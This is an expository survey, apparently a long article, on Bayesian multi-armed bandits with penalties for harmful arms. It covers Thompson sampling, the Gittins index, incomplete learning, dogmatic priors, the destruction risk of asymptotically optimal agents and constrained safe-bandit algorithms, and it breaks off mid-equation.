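# Bayesian bandits with penalties for restricting what a learning agent explores

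## Bandits, Bayesian updating and the kinds of penalty

A multi-armed bandit is a problem of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, an agent picks one of several actions and learns a little about that action from the payoff it receives. The actions are called arms, and choosing one is called pulling it, by analogy with a gambler at a slot machine (a "one-armed bandit") that has several levers with unknown odds. In a Bayesian bandit, the agent starts with a probability distribution over hypotheses about the arms and updates it after every pull.

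Some versions of the problem contain arms that do harm, such as a drug with dangerous side effects or an investment that can bankrupt the investor. The learner finds out what an arm does mainly by pulling it, but it should not pull a harmful arm. The question is how the learner can use its probabilities to avoid such arms and still explore enough to learn. The topic has no founding paper or established school. Work on it comes from bandit theory, research on safe exploration in reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and reward), and studies of bandits that can go bankrupt or must pay for feedback. Each of these areas uses different vocabulary.

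### Arms, regret and the reason to explore

Brunskill (2026), in *Lecture 10*, of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, defines a bandit by two things: a known set of arms and, for each arm $a$, an unknown probability distribution over rewards. In round $t$ the learner selects an arm $a_t$ and the environment returns a reward. The goal is the largest possible sum of rewards. Write $Q(a)$ for the mean reward of arm $a$ and $V^*$ for the mean reward of the best arm. The total regret after $T$ rounds is then

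$$L_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V^* - Q(a_t)\big)\right].$$

Regret is the gap between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by always pulling the best arm. Since $V^*$ is fixed, maximizing expected reward is the same as minimizing expected regret. The usual goal is sublinear regret, which means that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

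An example in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows why a learner should sometimes pull an arm that looks worse than another. Each of three arms gives a reward of 1 or 0. The learner has pulled the first arm a thousand times for 600 successes, the second a thousand times for 400, and the third only five times for 2. A greedy learner, which always takes the arm with the highest estimate, will keep pulling the first arm more or less forever. It is right to ignore the second arm, which is almost certainly worse. But five pulls are very little evidence about the third, and if that arm is better, the greedy learner will never find out. Exploiting means taking the arm that looks best now, and exploring means pulling another to learn about it, so a pull used for one is not available for the other.

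### A Bayesian update with numbers

A hypothesis is a complete guess about what each arm does. The prior gives the probability of each hypothesis before any data, and the posterior gives it afterwards. For an arm that pays 1 or 0, a hypothesis is just a success rate $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the usual prior is a Beta distribution, with density

$$p(\theta) \propto \theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$$

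and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes this as a very standard modelling choice in Bayesian analyses. The attraction is the arithmetic. A success has probability $\theta$ and a failure $1-\theta$, and multiplying the density by either one gives another Beta distribution. As Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, put it, a success turns Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ into Beta$(\alpha+1,\beta)$ and a failure turns it into Beta$(\alpha,\beta+1)$. The natural starting point is Beta(1,1), which treats every success rate as equally likely.

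Each update changes only the distribution for the arm that the learner pulled. The third arm of the example starts at Beta(1,1), with a mean of 0.5. Two successes and three failures bring it to Beta(3,4), with a mean of 3/7, or about 0.43, and a standard deviation of about 0.17. The first arm, after its thousand pulls, is at Beta(601,401), with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of about 0.015.

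Hypotheses need not form a continuous range. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction either in 1 percent of patients or in half of them, and the prior gives the bad case a probability of 0.10. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability it assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If the first patient has no reaction, the probability of the bad case falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.891), about 0.05. If the patient does react, it rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), about 0.85. That one reaction nearly settles the question, but observing it means that a patient has been seriously harmed.

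### Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal policy

An agent needs a rule for choosing which arm to pull given its posterior. Thompson sampling is the simplest rule that uses the whole posterior. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and pulls the arm that is best under that hypothesis. With Beta posteriors, this means drawing one success rate per arm and pulling the arm with the highest draw. In the three-arm example, Russo and colleagues give the probabilities of pulling each arm as about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. These are also the posterior probabilities that each arm is the best one, so the neglected third arm gets a fair number of trials and the second gets almost none.

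They also ran ten thousand simulations of a thousand rounds each, on arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The greedy learner sometimes kept choosing a poor arm. If the worst arm succeeds on the first two pulls, its estimate rises above the 0.5 assigned to the untried arms, and further pulls only confirm that its success rate is above 0.5. Thompson sampling was choosing the best arm by the last round in the vast majority of runs.

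The Bayes-optimal policy is more ambitious. It is the policy with the highest expected total payoff under the learner's own prior, counting what each pull will teach and how the learner will use the lesson. Take two rounds and two arms, one paying 0.55 for certain and one paying 1 or 0 with a Beta(1,1) prior. Pulling the certain arm twice earns 1.10. Pulling the uncertain arm first earns 0.5 on average. Half the time it succeeds, its expected payoff rises to 2/3, and the learner stays with it; otherwise the learner returns to the certain arm. The total is

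$$0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.55 \approx 1.108.$$

So with two rounds left the Bayes-optimal policy starts with the arm that looks worse, and with one round left it does not.

This sum is hard to compute for real problems. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) note that with $K$ yes-or-no arms and $n$ rounds, the exact calculation covers on the order of $n^{2K}$ belief states. One of their test problems had six arms and ten thousand rounds, which gives about $10^{48}$ states. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial on the best-known exception, repeats Tor Lattimore's name for it, the "miraculous case", because optimal policies for other problems are generally too hard to compute.

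William Thompson proposed what is now called Thompson sampling in 1933, for dividing patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. Researchers largely ignored it for decades, though several rediscovered it independently, until two papers around 2010 showed how well it worked in practice. John Gittins and D. M. Jones published the Gittins index in 1979. It yields the Bayes-optimal policy for independent arms with discounted rewards.

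### Why ordinary bandit theory can ignore danger

This setup has no notion of danger, and most bandit theory doesn't need one. Suppose there are ten arms, every payoff lies between 0 and 1, and the game lasts ten thousand rounds. Trying each arm once loses at most 10 in total, or a thousandth per round, and the learner can make up for it later. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) traces free exploration to the assumption that the expected loss from any one action is limited, which lets an algorithm try everything and still end with low average regret. Standard bandit algorithms therefore begin by pulling every arm at least once.

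Now suppose that pulling one of the ten arms carries a penalty of a million. Averaged over the entire game, a single pull loses 100 per round, while no arm can earn more than 1 in a round. Liaw and Plaut prove a sharper version. In their model, the learner can either act or abstain in each round, and the possible loss from acting grows with the distance between the present situation and familiar ones. If the average distance is infinite, there are payoffs under which any algorithm that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret. They use the word "catastrophe" only for errors like this, which no later gain can repair.

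They also describe the Heaven or Hell problem, in which one of two arms is unboundedly good, the other is unboundedly bad, and the learner has no way to tell which is which. No algorithm can do better than guess, so any guarantee requires a further assumption. For a Bayesian learner, the obvious place for that assumption is the prior.

### What a penalty can be

A penalty is a loss attached to an arm. Researchers attach it in at least four ways, which require rather different algorithms.

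The simplest kind of penalty is a negative reward. For example, drug A cures 70 percent of patients, scored +1 each, and injures the other 30 percent, scored −1 each. Drug B cures half and has no effect on the rest, who score 0. A's mean reward is 0.4 and B's is 0.5, so the learner comes to prefer B although it cures fewer people. The algorithm doesn't have to change, but someone has to decide how to weigh injuries against cures, and here one injury cancels one cure.

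Keeping the cost separate from the reward and setting a limit on it avoids that decision. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) summarizes a model by Chen and colleagues (2022) in which each pull returns a reward and a risk level. The learner looks for the arm with the highest expected reward among those whose risk stays below a preset limit. If the limit is 0.05, an arm with a reward of 0.6 and a risk of 0.01 is a better choice than one with a reward of 0.9 and a risk of 0.20, and would still be better if the other arm's reward were ten times as large. In other models the limit is a budget for the total cost of all pulls, and play stops when the budget is used up.

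Some losses end play permanently. In the survival bandit of Riou and colleagues, the learner starts with a budget $B$, each reward between −1 and 1 is added to it, and play stops once it reaches zero. Their examples are an investor who runs out of money and a drug trial that an ethics committee halts. If every pull wins or loses 1, the best arm wins 60 percent of the time and the budget is 3, then every policy has at least a $0.4^3$, or 6.4 percent, chance of ruin in the first three rounds. Ruin forfeits the rewards from all later rounds, and Riou and colleagues prove that no policy can achieve sublinear regret, even though rewards are bounded. The usual regret guarantees therefore assume that the learner can keep playing after losses, as well as that rewards are bounded. Riou and colleagues adopt a weaker goal, a policy that no other can improve on in one instance without doing worse in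 another. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) instead gives the learner an objective that combines expected reward with the avoidance of ruin, and a parameter $\lambda$ sets how much ruin counts.

The fourth form is a charge for exploring or observing, which applies whether or not the arm is harmful. In the bandit of Krueger and colleagues the learner collects every reward but sees it only on paying a fee $c$, so regret becomes

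$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\big)\right],$$

where $\mu^*$ is the best arm's mean, $R_t$ the reward, and $Q_t$ is 1 in rounds when the learner pays to look and 0 otherwise. In the two-round example above, exploring gained about 0.008, so any fee larger than that would end it. The best strategy is to pay for a while and then never again, because information loses value as the remaining rounds run out. Thompson sampling cannot find this strategy. Each hypothesis it draws is a complete account of the arms, and to a learner who believes a complete account, paying for information is pure waste.

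*Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) studies a variant in which the learner pays $c$ for each arm it observes, including arms it did not pull. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, each further pull incurs a charge that represents a person's time and effort, while skipping a round is free. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (2021) argues that any such fee requires someone to express the cost of feedback in units of reward, which is often infeasible, and sets a budget on feedback instead. This is the same approach as replacing a negative reward with a separate limit.

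### Discouraging an arm and forbidding it

The four forms matter less for what follows than whether a restriction discourages an arm or forbids it, a distinction that cuts across all four. A penalty that enters the sum of payoffs discourages an arm, but enough expected gain elsewhere in the sum can outweigh it. A rule forbids an arm by taking it off the list before the learner compares payoffs.

Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 1. A second arm gives either 2 every time or −1,000 every time, and the bad case has a prior probability of 0.9. Thompson sampling pulls the second arm in the first round with probability 0.1, because that is the probability that it is the better arm. This probability would still be 0.1 if the bad reward were −1,000,000.

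The Bayes-optimal policy does take the size of the loss into account. One pull of the second arm has an expected payoff of −899.8 and reveals the truth, after which the learner earns 2 per round with probability 0.1 and 1 per round otherwise. Over $T$ rounds, trying it beats leaving it alone when

$$-899.8 + 1.1\,(T-1) > T,$$

that is, when $T$ is above 9,009. In a game of a thousand rounds the penalty works. In a game of ten thousand the same learner, with the same beliefs, pulls the arm at once, accepting a 90 percent chance of the large loss for the sake of a small gain repeated many times. The protection also depends on getting the number right. If the designer had written −100 instead of −1,000, the turning point would have come at 909 rounds.

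A rule that forbids any arm with more than, say, a 5 percent probability of harm excludes this arm at every horizon. It requires a trustworthy probability of harm but no figure for how bad the harm is. However, if the arm is in fact the good one, the learner forgoes 1 per round for as long as the game lasts, so its regret is linear. It also never corrects its belief about the arm, because it never pulls it.

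Russo and colleagues describe a rule of this kind under the heading of caution. In each round, the learner applies Thompson sampling only to arms whose expected reward, given everything observed so far, is at least some floor $\underline{r}$. An excluded arm can become available again if it resembles a permitted one, because good results from the permitted arm can raise the excluded arm's estimate to the floor. If the arms are independent, pulling a permitted arm does not change that estimate, so the excluded arm stays out.

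## Penalties inside the expected payoff

How large a negative payoff has to be before a learner leaves an arm alone depends on how the learner uses its posterior.

In a simple example, a learner chooses each round between a safe arm, which always yields 0, and an unknown arm. The unknown arm yields either +1 every round, with prior probability 0.99, or −L every round, with probability 0.01. One pull reveals which. The learner's discount factor is 0.99, so a reward $t$ rounds ahead is multiplied by $0.99^t$. A reward of 1 every round forever is therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100.

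A learner that looks only one round ahead expects 0.99 − 0.01L from the unknown arm and tries it if L is below 99. A Bayes-optimal learner also counts the later rounds. If the arm is good, it keeps pulling and collects 100 in total. If the arm is bad, it pays L once and goes back to the safe arm. Trying the arm is worth

$$0.99\cdot 100 - 0.01\,L = 99 - 0.01\,L,$$

which is positive as long as L is below 9,900. So looking ahead makes the learner a hundred times more tolerant of the loss.

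Thompson sampling does not depend on L, just as it did not depend on the size of the loss in the earlier example, so the learner tries the unknown arm in the first round with probability 0.99. With probability 0.01 it draws the bad hypothesis, takes the safe arm, learns nothing and draws again. The probability that it has not tried the unknown arm after three rounds is one in a million. If L is 1,000,000, the expected payoff of this policy is about −9,900, compared with 0 for staying with the safe arm.

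### The Gittins index

With only one unknown arm, the Bayes-optimal choice takes one line of arithmetic. With several, the learner would have to plan over all of them at once. The Gittins index avoids this by giving each arm a score that depends on that arm alone. For an arm with current posterior $s$ and discount factor $\gamma$, the index is

$$G(s) = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t \,\middle|\, s\right]},$$

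where $r_t$ is the reward from pull $t$ and $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop pulling, which may depend on what the learner has seen. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit with a Continuous Payoff* (2026) explains the two parts: the numerator is the expected discounted reward up to the stopping point, and the denominator is the expected discounted number of pulls. The ratio is the best average reward per pull that any stopping rule can get out of the arm. In each round the learner pulls the arm with the highest index.

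To apply the formula, one has to find the best stopping rule. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes it as stopping when the index is no longer above its starting value. In the example, one good pull raises the index to 1 and one bad pull lowers it to −L, so the best rule is to stop after a bad pull and otherwise never. The numerator is then 99 − 0.01L, as before. The denominator is 0.99 · 100 + 0.01 · 1, or 99.01, so

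$$G = \frac{99 - 0.01\,L}{99.01}.$$

The safe arm has an index of 0, and G falls below 0 exactly when L passes 9,900.

| L | Expected payoff of one pull | One-round learner | Gittins index | Bayes-optimal learner | Thompson sampling, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.49 | tries it | 0.99 | tries it | tries it with probability 0.99 |
| 5,000 | −49.01 | leaves it | 0.49 | tries it | tries it with probability 0.99 |
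| 50,000 | −499.01 | leaves it | −4.05 | leaves it | tries it with probability 0.99 |

*The Gittins Index* defines an arm's index as the value of a sure alternative at which stopping and playing on are equally good. With L at 5,000, the learner would give up the unknown arm only for a safe arm with a payoff above 0.49 per round. The higher the safe arm's payoff, the smaller the penalty needed to keep the learner away from the unknown arm. If the safe payoff were 0.9 per round, a loss of about 989 would be enough.

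The index rule is Bayes-optimal only if the arms are independent, the horizon is infinite, and discounting is geometric (the same factor $\gamma$ in every round). *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) works through a finite-horizon case with two arms. The index rule chooses the second arm once a parameter of that arm passes about 0.082, while the Bayes-optimal policy chooses it only once the parameter passes about 0.116. In simulations with two arms and short horizons, the two policies behaved almost identically.

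### Incomplete learning

Suppose L is 10,000. The Bayes-optimal learner never pulls the unknown arm, even though its prior gives the arm a 0.99 probability of being good. Since it gets no data about the arm, that probability never changes. Under the prior, there is a 99% chance that the learner is giving up a discounted reward of 100 to avoid a loss that would not have happened. Avoiding the arm is still the right decision under that prior, but the decision would be just as stable if the prior were badly wrong.

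Economists call this incomplete learning, and it can happen without a penalty. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a shop's possible prices as arms. The seller doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each price and can find out only by charging it. Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand, because a few early refusals at the better price can make the seller drop it for good. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, found that under general conditions the learner's beliefs converge, but not always to the truth. Learning everything is optimal in only some of their cases. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, traced the effect to discounting. A discounting learner puts a finite value on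 everything it could still find out (at most 100 in the example above), so it will refuse any test whose expected loss is greater than that value.

A penalty makes the mistake lopsided. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, models a person who must repeatedly choose between crossing grass that may hide a snake and taking a long detour. The snake is there with some fixed but unknown probability, and only someone who crosses finds out whether it was there that day. If the probability were known, the person should take the detour whenever it exceeded

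$$p_c = \frac{C_{\text{detour}} - C_{\text{no snake}}}{C_{\text{snake}} - C_{\text{no snake}}},$$

where each $C$ is a cost. If a clear crossing costs 0, a detour 1 and a bite 20, the critical probability is 5 percent.

When the person has to learn the probability, the Gittins rule is to take the detour once the index of crossing is no higher than the detour's sure payoff. De Lara shows that under this policy the person switches at most once, from crossing to avoiding, and only immediately after a bite. De Lara also shows that a person who stops crossing tends to overestimate the danger when a bite is unlikely. This is because an arm's index is never below its expected payoff on the next pull, so someone who stops must put the chance of a snake at 5 percent or more. If the true chance is 3 percent, that estimate is too high, and it stays too high because the person never crosses again. Someone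 who underestimates the danger keeps crossing and getting evidence, which tends to correct the error, though they suffer some bites in the process.

In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins test whether incomplete learning is rare, or whether small amounts of exploration by many people add up. Their agents arrive one after another, and each controls $m$ consecutive rounds with two unknown arms and the option to skip. Each agent sees the results of all earlier pulls and follows the Bayes-optimal policy for its own $m$ rounds, so it may explore, but only for its own benefit. The agents may care about the sum of their rewards, the best single reward or the worst one. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, might care about the worst because a single crash would outweigh everything else.

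They prove that learning fails with positive probability for every Beta prior and every such scoring rule that ignores the order of the rewards, provided the cost per pull is small enough. Learning fails when the arm that looked worse at first is better by a fixed margin, yet all the agents together pull it no more than a fixed number of times. Regret averaged over the prior then grows linearly. When $m$ is 2, or when only the best or the worst reward counts, failure has positive probability at any cost per pull, though the regret bound is informative only if the better arm is still worth having after costs.

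The proof concerns what happens after a bad start. Suppose $m$ is 3, the first arm's estimate stays around 0.6, and the second arm starts at Beta(1,1) and fails twice, which makes its posterior Beta(1,3). Two more successes would only bring the posterior to Beta(3,3), whose mean of 0.5 is still below 0.6. No agent with three rounds will open with that arm, and the next agent sees the same record. If the second arm's true success rate is 0.8, this start has a 4 percent chance of happening.

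The guaranteed probability of failure has the form $q^m$, where $q$ depends on the prior, so it shrinks quickly as episodes get longer. The result concerns a group of short-sighted agents and gives little information about a single patient learner. But it shows that agents can each be Bayes-optimal and still fail to learn as a group.

### Priors that rule out exploration

A single patient learner can get stuck just as firmly if its prior is bad enough. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for AIXI, a theoretical Bayes-optimal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI's prior gives some weight to every computable environment, but that breadth does not guarantee that the agent will overcome an initial bias.

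They start from an ordinary prior of this kind, whose averaged predictions they call $\xi$, and choose any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. They then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$ and pays 0 for ever after the first deviation. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so 0 for ever is the worst possible outcome. The new prior mixes the two:

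$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same observations, so the posterior probability of $\nu$ stays at 1/(1 + ε). Deviating from $\pi$ is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), because it earns nothing if $\nu$ is true and at most 1 otherwise. The agent therefore sticks to $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than ε on average.

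With ε at 0.01, the agent is 99 percent sure that any deviation from $\pi$ leads to permanent zero reward. If $\pi$ is "always pull the first arm" and that arm gives an average reward of 0.02, the agent will pull it forever, even if the second arm gives a reward of 1 every time. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior dogmatic. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction by pairing each environment with a much more heavily weighted twin that behaves identically under $\pi$ but punishes any departure from it.

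AIXI's predictions about its own chosen policy still converge to the truth, and its remaining errors concern actions it never takes. Leike and Hutter note an exception in which the Bayes-optimal policy does approach the best possible one. This happens if every hypothesis describes an ergodic environment, where the agent can always get back from any state to any other, and the agent becomes more and more far-sighted. No mistake is permanent in such an environment, so the danger that a penalty represents is absent.

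The dogmatic prior shows that Bayes-optimality alone guarantees little, although nobody would choose a prior of exactly this form by accident. Almost any behaviour, including never exploring, is Bayes-optimal under some prior. The usual remedy is to add exploration that the expected payoff does not justify. Leike and Hutter suggest this, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends it, with Thompson sampling as an example.

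### Exploring enough to be destroyed

The remedy has a cost of its own. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, ask what happens to an agent that explores enough to be sure of doing well eventually. They call a policy $\pi$ strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}.$$

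Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that happened before round $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the policy's expected future reward from that point, and $V^*_\nu$ is the highest expected future reward any policy could achieve from there. An agent that has fallen into a trap still meets this standard, since no policy could do better from inside the trap. Sublinear regret is a much stronger requirement, because it compares the agent with what was possible at the start.

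The theorem needs two further conditions. The first, the No Heaven Assumption, is that the agent's expected future reward in the true environment does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum. The second is that the event in question, such as the agent's destruction, is "accessible infinitely often". This means that a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed, computable course of action, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. By the theorem, with probability 1, any event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense.

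The main step of the proof is to show that the agent never stops trying any course of action. Suppose it follows some course of action in a recurring situation only nine times. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the tenth attempt, after which every reward is the maximum forever. This environment is computable, so the guarantee must hold there too. The agent can't distinguish the two environments before the tenth attempt, so it never makes that attempt in either. In the second environment, it therefore keeps earning clearly less than the maximum reward available to it, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of attempts.

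Now suppose the course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. With ε at 0.001, this bound is about 37 percent after a thousand attempts and less than one in ten thousand after ten thousand. The agent can avoid destruction only if the opportunities to try the action cease. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities incapacitated, reasoning that a real-world agent that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too.

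They prove a slightly weaker version for agents that approach the optimum only on average over time, including a version of Thompson sampling that acts on each draw for a while before drawing again. The same result holds for that agent and the other two asymptotically optimal agents in their review even without the No Heaven Assumption. However, the theorem sets no time limit, so an agent could satisfy it and still run safely for longer than anyone would ever use it.

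The theorem doesn't apply to Bayes-optimal agents because they can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, with a prior probability of 1/2 that the change never comes and 1/4 that it has already happened at the start. Trying the second action in the first round, and staying with it if it pays, is worth 0.5875 per round on average, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets 0, however, the probability that the change never comes rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent does better to stop, even though it may miss a reward of 1 in every later round without finding out.

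Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep trying. They report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

In an online discussion, a reader asked the authors why they didn't simply conclude that agents should be Bayes-optimal. One of them replied that he could say little in general about how much a Bayesian agent will explore, because that depends entirely on its prior. The Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and staying safe less badly than the asymptotically optimal one does, but nothing shows that it strikes the right balance. He preferred to let a trusted mentor do the exploring.

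Another reader objected that the guarantee covers universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow, and that an agent that rules those out could do well with much less exploration. The author accepted the point about physics but maintained that more ordinary uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. A third reader thought some exploration is plainly safe, since a person can be unsure whether they will like a new food but quite sure it isn't poisonous.

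That last objection seems right. The payoff sum combines how good the arm might be and how dangerous it might be into one number, and the learner acts only on that number.

### How much harm a penalty allows

The two-arm example shows how the total sets the risk. Let $q$ be the prior probability that the arm is bad, and let $A$ be the discounted value of a good arm, which was 100 above. The Bayes-optimal learner tries the arm when

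$$q < \frac{A}{A+L}.$$

With L at 5,000 and $A$ at 100, the learner accepts any risk below about 2 percent. If the good arm pays 10 per round instead of 1, $A$ is 1,000 and the limit rises to almost 17 percent. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 has the same effect. Neither change alters the harm or L.

In general, a Bayes-optimal policy must have an expected total payoff of at least 0, because the learner could always take the safe arm and earn 0. If its total discounted gains can't exceed $A$, the expected discounted number of losses is at most $A/L$. This bound holds on average over the learner's own prior, which may be wrong. With $L$ at 5,000, a learner that believes 1 percent of such arms are bad will still try the arm, and if half of them are in fact bad, it will do harm half of the time.

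Even with a correct prior, the risks add up. Suppose a learner treats a hundred unrelated illnesses, and for each one there is an untried drug that behaves like the unknown arm, with L again at 5,000. Each drug is worth trying, so the learner tries all of them. The expected total payoff is 4,900, and the probability that at least one drug does harm is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 percent. Raising L doesn't change that probability until L reaches 9,900. Above that, the learner tries none of the drugs, even though about 99 of them would have worked.

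## Keeping a separate estimate of each arm's risk

The learner can instead keep two estimates for each arm, one of its reward and one of its risk, and compare rewards only among arms whose risk is under a fixed limit $\rho$. It still has to find out which arms are over the limit, and often it can only do so by pulling them.

Algorithms of this kind offer one of three guarantees. Some guarantee that they will pull arms over the limit only rarely in total, and others that, with high probability, they will never pull one. The rest guarantee only that each choice is acceptable on average under the learner's beliefs at the time. The difference matters a good deal to a patient who joins a trial at the start, before it has produced data on each arm's risk.

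### Few violations in total

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, give each arm $k$ an unknown mean reward $\mu_k$ and an unknown mean risk $\nu_k$, both between 0 and 1. Each pull returns a noisy sample of both. If $\mu^*$ is the highest mean reward among arms with risk at most $\rho$, and $A_t$ is the arm pulled in round $t$, the regret is

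$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(\mu^* - \mu_{A_t},\; \nu_{A_t} - \rho\big).$$

Because the formula takes the maximum in every round, neither high rewards nor safer rounds can make up for a round with excess risk. Chen and colleagues give an example in which one arm has reward 1/2 and no risk, and another has reward 1 and risk 1. If the limit is 0.1 and applies only to the average over the whole trial, the best plan gives the harmful arm to a tenth of the patients. The formula above penalizes each of those pulls by 0.9. The penalty per pull is very small for an arm barely over the limit. Chen and colleagues defend this by arguing that slightly more nausea than intended is acceptable for a few patients if it helps to find a better drug.

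Their algorithm is optimistic about both reward and risk. It computes an upper confidence bound on each arm's reward and a lower confidence bound on its risk, then pulls the arm with the highest reward bound among those whose lower risk bound is at most $\rho$. An arm therefore stays available until there is enough data to conclude that its risk is over the limit. The algorithm never rules out an untried arm, and its basic version starts by pulling every arm once.

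How often it pulls an unsafe arm depends on how hard it is to tell that arm's risk from the limit. The measure of this is the divergence

$$d(a\,\|\,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

which is small when the two rates are close. For an unsafe arm that pays at least as well as the best safe arm, the leading term of the bound on expected pulls is $\log T / d(\nu_k\,\|\,\rho)$. In one of their simulations the limit was 0.5, and an arm with a risk of 0.6 paid exactly as well as the best safe arm. Over 50,000 rounds the formula gives 537 pulls, and the algorithm made about 550. If an unsafe arm also pays less than the best safe arm, the learner drops it once either fault is clear.

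Chen and colleagues prove that any algorithm that performs well on every problem of this kind must pull such an arm a number of times that grows at least as fast as $\log T$. An algorithm that stopped pulling risky-looking arms sooner would also abandon some arms that are under the limit but whose early results looked bad, and it would lose reward in every later round.

The algorithm has three versions. The first uses confidence bounds for both reward and risk, the second replaces the reward bounds with Thompson sampling, and the third uses posteriors for both. In the third version, drawing a risk for each arm from its posterior and permitting the arm if the draw is under the limit would fail when the best safe arm has a risk of exactly $\rho$. The posterior for that arm's risk stays centred near the limit however much data the learner has, so a good share of the draws land above the limit.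 The learner therefore keeps excluding its best safe arm, and regret grows linearly. Thompson sampling works for rewards because it compares the draws with each other, whereas this rule would compare them with a fixed number.

They fix this by permitting an arm as long as the posterior probability that its risk is under the limit is at least $\delta_t$, which shrinks over time. In simulations, $\delta_t = 1/(t+1)$ worked best. With this threshold, in round 99 the learner may still pull an arm that it is 99 percent sure is over the limit. Excluded arms can also become permitted again. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and an arm has done harm on all three of its pulls. Under the slightly shifted posterior that Chen and colleagues use, Beta(3,1), the probability that its risk is under the limit is $0.1^3$, or 0.001. The rule therefore excludes the arm until round 999, when $\delta_t$ falls to 0.001.

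Another test of the three versions used results from a trial of a rheumatoid arthritis drug at doses of 0, 25, 75, 150 and 300 mg. The infection rates were 16.0, 25.9, 18.4, 20.9 and 29.3 percent. With a limit of 21 percent, the best permitted dose is 75 mg, and 25 and 300 mg are over the limit. The fully Bayesian version did best, and all three stayed well within the theoretical bounds. But the runs lasted about 50,000 rounds, far more than the number of patients a trial of this kind would enrol. The leading term of the bound allows 876 unsafe pulls over that many rounds, and a number of violations that is small by that standard could affect a large share of the patients in a real trial.

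### No violation in any round

Some learners have to be safe from the first round. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, call this hard enforcement and say that it is achievable only if the learner knows a safe action in advance. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) likewise assumes that the learner knows a strictly safe policy, because trying arbitrary policies risks breaking the safety limit.

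One safe arm isn't enough if the arms are independent, because pulling it gives no information about the others. Work on this promise therefore mostly uses linear bandits. Each action is a vector $x$, such as a combination of drug doses, and its expected reward is the inner product $\langle x,\theta\rangle$ with an unknown vector $\theta$. The learner can then take a small step away from the safe action and use the result as evidence about larger steps in the same direction.

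Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, work this out for a floor on expected reward, with no separate risk. The learner knows a baseline arm whose expected reward is at least $b_0$, and in every round the expected reward of its chosen arm must be at least $b$ with high probability. The difference $b_0 - b$ is its exploration budget. Suppose the baseline pays at least 0.6, the floor is 0.5, and no action can pay less than −1. A mixture with weight $w$ on an unknown action is safe in the worst case if

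$$0.6\,(1-w) - w \ge 0.5,$$

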